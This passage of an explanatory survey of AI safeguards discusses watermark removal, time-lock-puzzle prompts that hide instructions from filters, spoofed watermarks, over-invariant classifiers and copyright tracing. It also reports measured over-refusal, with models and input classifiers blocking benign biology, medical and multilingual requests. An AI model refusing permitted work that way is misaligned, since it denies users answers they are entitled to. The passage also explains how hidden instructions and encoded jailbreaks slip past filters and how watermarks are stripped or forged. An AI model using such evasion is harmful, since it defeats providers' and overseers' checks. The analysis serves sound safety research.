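These attacks used editors and judges from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have probably made the attack easier. A better judge approves fewer bad edits, and a better editor can replace a whole argument in one step, so the walk doesn't have to pass through self-contradictory essays. Recent rewriting tests are consistent with this for watermarks carried by single words. In the SemField experiments, for example, one rewrite by a 2026 model usually hid the green-list watermark.

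The best semantic watermarks survived most of the same rewrites. These results don't refute the theorem, because that rewriter was paraphrasing and the theorem also allows the attacker to change the meaning. An attacker who did so would probably remove the watermarks more often.

Zhang and colleagues expect progress in AI to favour the attacker in another way. In a thought experiment, they add conditions to a prompt until only one good answer remains, which leaves no choice of answers in which to embed a watermark. Models in 2023 couldn't meet such demanding conditions. Access to equally good unmarked models is a simpler development that may matter more, because an attacker who has one doesn't need the walk. The theorem is most useful where the marked model writes clearly better than the attacker's unmarked ones, because the attacker's judge and editor can both be much weaker than the model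 they attack.

### Prompts that a fast filter can't tell apart

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters rather than watermarks in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are locked messages that take very little time to make and that anyone can open after a set amount of computing.

In one kind of puzzle, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Starting from 2 and dividing by 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a standard theorem to reduce the ten squarings to two. In a real puzzle, the number used in place of 77 is so large that nobody else can find its factors, and there may be millions of squarings. Each squaring needs the result of the last, so buying more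 computers doesn't help.

An ordinary prompt contains many arbitrary choices of wording, which can be treated as random numbers. In the proof, the attacker replaces those numbers with a puzzle and an instruction locked inside it, both of which look random until somebody solves the puzzle. The resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that has to decide much sooner can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, because that would require breaking the puzzle in less time than it takes to solve.

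The theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a method of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. This assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve quickly as cryptographers believe.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but the one in the proof is contrived. It searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, which no developer would want. Ball and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that artificial-looking weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million through an Ethereum contract flaw that had once seemed theoretical. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, adds small experiments in which encoding known jailbreaks usually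 helped them get past two guard models.

The theorem described in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) rules out a fully reliable filter that uses little compute and that a third party could attach to any model without looking inside it. The article overstates this result by presenting it as holding for any filter-based system. A particular model may never search its prompts for hidden puzzles, in which case a puzzle in the prompt has no effect.

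Ball and colleagues conclude that resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. This conclusion also goes further than the proof, which covers only filters that work from outside the model. An activation probe reads the model's internal activations, so it can use what the model has computed after solving the puzzle.

Ball and colleagues show that if the model cooperates with the attacker and they share a secret key, even a filter that runs for longer than the model fails, as long as it can't break the encryption. Such a model is more like one with a planted backdoor than an ordinary chatbot that someone has tricked.

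### Harm that appears later

If the hidden prompt led to a plainly harmful answer, an output filter could still block it. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about outputs. For any model, they construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

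The puzzle goes in the answer and takes too long for either the model or the filter to solve. Only people outside the system, who have much more time, can find out what the answer contained. In a more realistic example, a model writes a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A filter might have to predict how the plan would work in practice before it could reject it.

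This theorem does not apply when harm is easy to recognise. A plain-language recipe for a weapon is harmful as soon as someone can read it, and Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build in such cases. The proof shows that filters cannot catch some harms, but the content that providers most want to block is often written out in full.

### A watermark as a hiding place

Some filters rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could defeat such a filter with a watermark that survives every edit the filter makes. For example, if the filter only replaces words with synonyms, the attacker could write an innocent-looking prompt and encode an instruction in a watermark that survives any such replacement. A model built to detect the watermark could then recover the instruction from the rewritten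 prompt.

A provider that watermarks its outputs wants the signal to survive other people's rewriting. A provider that rewrites its users' prompts to remove hidden instructions faces the same problem with the roles reversed, because it wants no signal to survive. A proof that synonym replacement destroys every hidden instruction would therefore also prove that no watermark of this type survives synonym replacement.

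The random walk from *Watermarks in the Sand* removes any mark, but it is unsuitable as a filter because it may change the meaning of the text. For example, it could turn a question about tax into an equally well-written question about gardening. A filter has to keep what the user asked for, so an attacker can hide a signal in whatever the filter must preserve.

As with the puzzles, the theorem holds only if the model reads the hidden signal. The watermark must also be undetectable, in the time available, to anyone without the key. Many practical watermarks don't meet this condition. For instance, an observer with enough text can learn a fixed green list. The argument is best read as a warning to providers who expect paraphrasing to remove every hidden signal from a prompt.

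### Undecidable in general, often easy in practice

Glukhov and colleagues, who described how an attacker can split a task into permitted parts, also argue that judging the meaning of a text can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm can judge every case correctly. Their argument concerns programs, which a user may ask a model to write or explain.

Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will ever delete a user's files. For any program *P* that deletes nothing, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files exactly when *P* finishes, so the filter could tell whether any such *P* finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. Rice's theorem extends this conclusion to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

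Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result "does not technically apply" to real systems, because real computers have limited memory and models produce answers of limited length. Even without those limits, undecidability would show only that a filter must misjudge some program, not how often it must fail. A cautious filter can block whatever it can't verify. For example, a provider could allow only programs that finish within a minute on an isolated machine without touching any files. This rule would wrongly refuse many useful programs, but undecidability would not help harmful ones get past it.

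Virus scanners face the same undecidable problem. They catch a lot of malicious software, but attackers still find ways past them. How often attackers succeed depends on the quality of the scanner and the effort of the attacker, and the theorem predicts neither. The theorem also doesn't apply to a weapon recipe in ordinary prose, which a reader can judge without running any code.

Glukhov and colleagues offer another proof for systems with limits on length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible code to its answer, that the user may know how to undo the code, and that the filter must treat a coded text exactly like the original. One such code swaps a forbidden recipe with the phrase "good morning". If the user might have that code, the filter would have to forbid "good morning" and, by the same reasoning, every other text, so the provider has to permit everything or nothing.

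The proof is valid, but the requirement is unreasonably strict. A code that turns "good morning" into a complete recipe must contain the recipe, so its owner learns nothing from the model. Practical codes follow a general rule, and the user usually has to explain that rule in the request, where an exchange classifier can read it. Glukhov and colleagues don't extend this second proof to filters on inputs. Ball and colleagues' time-lock construction is stronger in one respect, because the recipient needs no secret, only more computing time than the filter uses.

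Vassilev (2025) makes a related claim, which has received official backing. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, he adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will evade them. He shows that a checker cannot prove that printing a certain prompt takes a program of at least *n* bits. If it could, a program shorter than *n* bits could search for the first such proof and print the prompt, which would contradict what the checker had proved.

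This limits what anyone can prove about how compressible a prompt is, but a filter has to decide whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev's theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt and so lets no attack through, so the theorem can't establish that a successful attack always exists.

NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the proof in June 2026 and presented it as a reason to keep testing and updating guardrails. The advice is sensible, but experiments with adaptive attackers support it far better than the proof does.

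### The assumptions in deployed systems

Deployed filters are usually much weaker than the models they protect, as the time-lock theorem assumes. Ball and colleagues note that larger guards would add delay and cost. A cascade that sends suspicious prompts to a stronger classifier doesn't solve this, because the hidden prompt is designed to look ordinary to the first stage. Users can ask capable models to decode text that a small guard can't read, so a mild version of the contrived behaviour already exists.

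Whether the filter has to work from outside the model depends on who runs it. An outside auditor, or a company that builds a product on someone else's model, may see only the prompts and answers. The provider can read the model's internal states and train the model to refuse a harmful instruction after decoding it. For this reason, Ball and colleagues want auditors to have access to model weights.

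For watermarks, the attacker's judge and editor both exist and are getting better. It is much less certain that small edits can reach every good answer in a practical number of steps. This uncertainty matters a great deal for semantic watermarks but hardly at all for marks carried by single words, which an ordinary paraphrase usually removes.

The conditions for reliable detection without a watermark are most likely to be met when an account posts hundreds of times without changing its methods, but they are not met for a single essay by an unfamiliar writer.

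Most of these theorems don't establish how much time or money an attack takes. A proof that an attack exists doesn't show whether finding it would take an afternoon or a thousand years. Vassilev's stated aim for NIST is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The limit on monitors that can't link an attacker's accounts is more informative, because it relates the share of attacks that succeed to the number of innocent requests a provider must block.

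## What goes wrong when a safeguard ignores form too readily?

The equation *D*(*T*(*x*)) = *D*(*x*) should hold only for changes that keep what the attacker needs. If a change removes the harm from a request or reverses the meaning of a statement, the verdict may have to change too. A safeguard is excessively invariant if it gives the same verdict when the verdict should have changed. Developers risk this error whenever they teach a safeguard to ignore rewording, because two texts can have nearly the same words, or nearly the same embedding, and mean opposite things.

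### Classifiers that ignore too much

The clearest measurements come from image recognition. An attacker can often fool an image classifier by changing the pixels so slightly that a person barely notices. Developers respond by training the classifier to give the same answer for every image within a certain distance of the original. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to show that this distance can be too large. Changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, but a classifier that ignores changes of that size still labels the new image a 3.

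For 87% of test images, one digit classifier gave the correct answer and was mathematically proven to keep it if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 digits by hand within that limit and asked people to label them. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The classifier matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same even when an edit has changed which digit the image shows.

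Training against small changes seems to have caused the problem. In another test, an automatic method altered a few pixels in each image, and the researchers kept the images that people now labelled differently. An ordinary classifier matched the new labels 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five hardened ones. Not all five were built to withstand this kind of change. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

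If a distance measure makes some harmless changes larger than some changes that alter the true label, no single tolerance can be right for both. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure without this fault is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Embeddings have the same fault. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ by two unimportant words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the harmless change also accepts the reversal of meaning. This is a single pair, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a similar test, in which a paraphrase should score well above a negation.

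### False statements that keep the watermark

A watermark that survives editing too easily can harm the provider. In an attack researchers call piggyback spoofing, someone could take a chatbot's accurate answer about a medicine, change "safe" to "unsafe", and publish it with the provider's watermark still detectable.

A small edit weakens the watermark only slightly. The earlier passage had 140 green tokens out of 200 and a score of 5.66. Replacing two separate one-token words affects at most four positions, because each word also determines the green list for the next one. Even if all four turn from green to red, the score is still 5.09, well above the threshold of 4.

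Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, tested this at scale. They had GPT-4 change a word or two in green-list texts from Llama 2 7B to make them false. Of the altered texts, 94% stayed above the threshold. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. In one example, an edited biography made Alan Turing an American born in 1950, and its score stayed at 5.98. They also inserted offensive words at random into texts with three kinds of watermark. The median text still had a detectable watermark after insertions equal to more than 20% of its length.

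Pang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable: the more edits a mark survives, the more false material an attacker can add. A high score is good evidence that a model chose most of the words, but not that it made a particular claim. They suggest combining the watermark with a digital signature, a code that the provider computes from the text with a private key. An attacker can't forge a signature for altered text, but changing a single character invalidates the original signature.

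Semantic watermarks inherit the encoder's weakness with negation, even though they tie the mark to meaning. If negating a text left its overall embedding 98% similar, as in the example about grants, SemField-PL's average score on OPT-1.3B would fall only from 4.61 to about 4.5, compared with 3.25 after a full rewrite. Negating the text would then damage the mark far less than paraphrasing it faithfully. Gumma and colleagues did not test such edits, and the 98% figure comes from a different encoder. However, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the problem as general and retrains MPNet, the type of encoder SemField uses, to reduce it.

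SemField's tolerance of reordering and deletion creates a similar problem. An editor could reverse cause and effect by rearranging intact sentences, or remove every caveat from a medical answer, and the mark would usually remain.

### Marks that break when the meaning changes

One remedy is to train the watermark to distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, derive the green list from the meaning of the whole text. Their training set pairs each text with a faithful paraphrase and with a version that reverses its sentiment or contains hate speech. The loss for each trio is

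max(0, *s*(altered) − *s*(paraphrase) + α),

where *s* is the similarity between the original's list and the other text's list, and α is the required margin. For example, if the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.7, the altered text 0.6 and α is 0.3, the loss is 0.2. Training therefore pushes the two further apart until the gap reaches 0.3.

The table gives AUROC for news texts that Llama-3.1-8B reworded while applying each watermark. Lower is better in the last two columns, because the provider doesn't want those texts attributed to it.

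| Watermark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100.0% | 72.7% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Unigram | 99.5% | 82.0% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Scheme by An and colleagues | 98.0% | 72.0% | 34.7% | 34.4% |

The scheme does what its designers intended, but they tested it on the same kinds of alteration they used in training. Inserting a wrong date changes neither the sentiment nor the politeness of a text, so the mark might survive that edit. The scheme also creates a new way to remove the mark. A student who doesn't care what an essay argues could reverse its tone, and the detector would probably treat the result as unmarked.

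In *DualGuard*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) try to keep the watermark and add a warning for spoofed text. They train two signals to agree on ordinary text and diverge on malicious text, so that divergence serves as the warning. For news texts from OPT-1.3B, the warning had an AUROC of 93%, but it caught only 35% of spoofed texts at a 5% false positive rate, and 82% at 10%. Because the signals are trained to separate benign from malicious text, a politely worded falsehood may not trigger the warning either.

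Other schemes detect any edit, whether or not it changes the meaning. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, place two signals in each token. The robust signal depends on one preceding token, so it usually survives editing. The fragile signal depends on all the text so far, so one changed word scrambles it from that point on. The detector classifies text as intact if both signals are strong, and as tampered if only the robust one is. At a 1% false alarm rate, it flagged 89.5% to 100% of the altered texts, while four single-signal watermarks flagged at most 23.1%. After a Dipper paraphrase, the robust signal still identified 79% to 92% of the texts.

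These tests changed many more words than Pang and colleagues did, allowing edits to at least 5% of the text. Later edits also disturb less of the fragile signal. In a 300-token text, a change at token 30 scrambles nine tenths of the signal, but a change at token 290 leaves almost all of it intact. A "not" added in the last sentence could therefore go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest scoring the end of the text separately.

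*Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark designed to locate edits. It divides a text into blocks of eight tokens. Seven tokens each stand for a 0 or a 1, and the eighth marks the end of the block. Only 10 of the 128 possible seven-bit patterns are valid, so an edit usually produces an invalid one. When a language model made realistic edits to answers from Qwen3-8B, the strongest version flagged 93% of the blocks with benign edits, such as grammar corrections, and 90% of those with malicious ones. Deng and colleagues explain that the detector responds to structural change, not intent.

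The flags can direct a reviewer to a short passage, but this version raised perplexity from 2.0 to 67.0, and an unedited 18-block answer already contained 1.3 invalid blocks on average. An earlier scheme, in *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025), is less effective when an edit changes only one or two tokens, and an attacker can reverse a claim with an edit that small.

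### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Refusals can fail in the same way. One person asks how to poison a dog, and another asks how to tell whether a dog has eaten poison. The subject is the same, and a safeguard that blocks both has ignored the words that distinguish them. Some wrongful refusals instead come from giving too much weight to single words. A programmer who asks how to "kill" a running program might get a refusal because of the verb.

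Two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure such errors. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes XSTest, from 2024, as containing 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench covers ten sensitive categories and has a harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard. OR-Bench's standard classifier sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses that classifier for both benchmarks and counts either type of refusal as an error.

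Recent models still make many such errors. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Its input classifier blocked 17.4%, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore have fixed only about a quarter of these failures. Across a larger pool from several benchmarks, the classifier blocked 517 of 5,914 prompts externally labelled as benign (8.7%). Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input blocks.

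Biology and medicine have produced more extreme results. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%, though the test used only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all the benchmark's prompts, benign or not, so a low refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model is better at distinguishing benign prompts from the rest. Refusal rates also varied with the framing of the prompts. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all prompts under the standard framing and 86.7% under another.

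*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions from RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none. The refusals were blocks that returned no text, which suggests that a filter stopped the requests before the model answered. All the questions used one standard prompt, so its wording may have contributed.

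Wrongful refusals also vary by language. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended medical questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, or about 16, and 14 of those were in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 and o4-mini refused less than 0.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, so the gap between languages has almost disappeared on this test, which counts only explicit refusals. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied requests to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language. The models wrongly refused substantially more of these requests in Spanish. Sentence length did not explain the difference, but the paper suggests that informal or idiomatic expressions may.

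A model can refuse too many harmless requests and answer too many harmful ones in the same language. Wang and colleagues found that some models' internal states for harmful and harmless requests are closer together in languages other than English. Where the two groups overlap, moving the refusal threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

### A small error rate across a million exchanges

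Benchmarks such as OR-Bench consist of unusually difficult prompts, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. But because harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, most of a safeguard's alarms can be false even when its false positive rate is very low.

Suppose a filter checks one million exchanges, ten of which are harmful, and catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table shows what it flags on average.

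| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 9.5 | about 500 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | about 10 | 49% |

In general, if π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, the share of alarms that are right is

(TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

Catching all ten harmful exchanges instead of 95% of them would add half a true alarm, while halving the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would spare about 500 people a false alarm. Anthropic's latest cascade refuses 0.05% of production traffic, which is roughly in this range, though nobody outside the company knows how much of that traffic is harmful.

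Whether 1,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the provider does after each one. If each false alarm denies a user a single answer, a provider might accept them to stop nine attempts at a weapon. Closing 1,000 innocent users' accounts would be much harder to justify. A second check before closing accounts can help. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about nine true and ten false alarms remain. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both respond to the same alarming words.

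The false alarms also won't be spread evenly. If 1% of the exchanges concern biology and all 1,000 false alarms fall among them, biologists lose one answer in ten while the overall rate is still 0.1%. A filter can therefore look almost harmless in a company's traffic figures while causing serious problems for a particular profession. Stateful monitors have the same problem, since their wrongful blocks fall on people whose work resembles part of an attack.

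### Ordinary rewriting

Most people who transform a text do so for innocent reasons, such as translating a letter, shortening a report or correcting their grammar with a chatbot. A watermark in the corrected text shows that a model chose some of the words, but the argument may be entirely the user's own.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to be marked, except where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A detector has only the finished text, so it can't determine whether the meaning came from the user or the model.

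The basic version of SemField still flagged watermarked text 37% to 53% of the time when unrelated sentences made up 80% of it. Someone who writes 40 sentences and adds ten watermarked ones from a chatbot could therefore have the whole document flagged. The flag would correctly indicate that the document contains watermarked text, but a teacher would be wrong to conclude from it that a machine had written the essay.

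### Copying ideas and copying expression

A tool that traces training data by its meaning can also flag material that copyright law does not protect, because the law covers expression and not ideas or facts. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, concepts and discoveries from protection, whatever form a work presents them in. Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, makes the same distinction.

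In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a telephone company had planted invented entries in its directory to catch copiers. A rival directory contained 1,309 of the company's listings, including four of the invented ones. The invented entries proved the copying, but the US Supreme Court found no infringement, because the listings were facts and arranging them alphabetically took no creativity. A planted fact, or a signature made of true facts, such as SemTrace's, may likewise show that someone used a document but not that they broke the law.

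The same limit applies to theories. *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios* (1980) concerned a book that argued a crew member had sabotaged the airship *Hindenburg*. A later film used that theory, and a federal appeals court held that copyright did not protect the theory. A tracer based on meaning could easily find a strong match between the book and the film.

However, copyright extends beyond exact wording. The US Copyright Act gives authors control over derivative works, including translations, so an unauthorised translation of a novel can infringe even if it shares no words with the original. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand warned that if copyright protected only the literal text, a plagiarist could escape by making "immaterial variations". Yet the court found no infringement, because the play and film in dispute shared little beyond stock characters and a marriage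 between the children of a Jewish and an Irish family.

No similarity threshold matches the line copyright draws between ideas and expression. A court asks which elements two works share and how specific they are, while comparing embeddings gives a single score that mixes theme, facts and expression. A tracer could still help an author find passages to compare side by side. If the shared material is expression, the author would also need evidence of copying, because copyright does not forbid writing the same thing independently.
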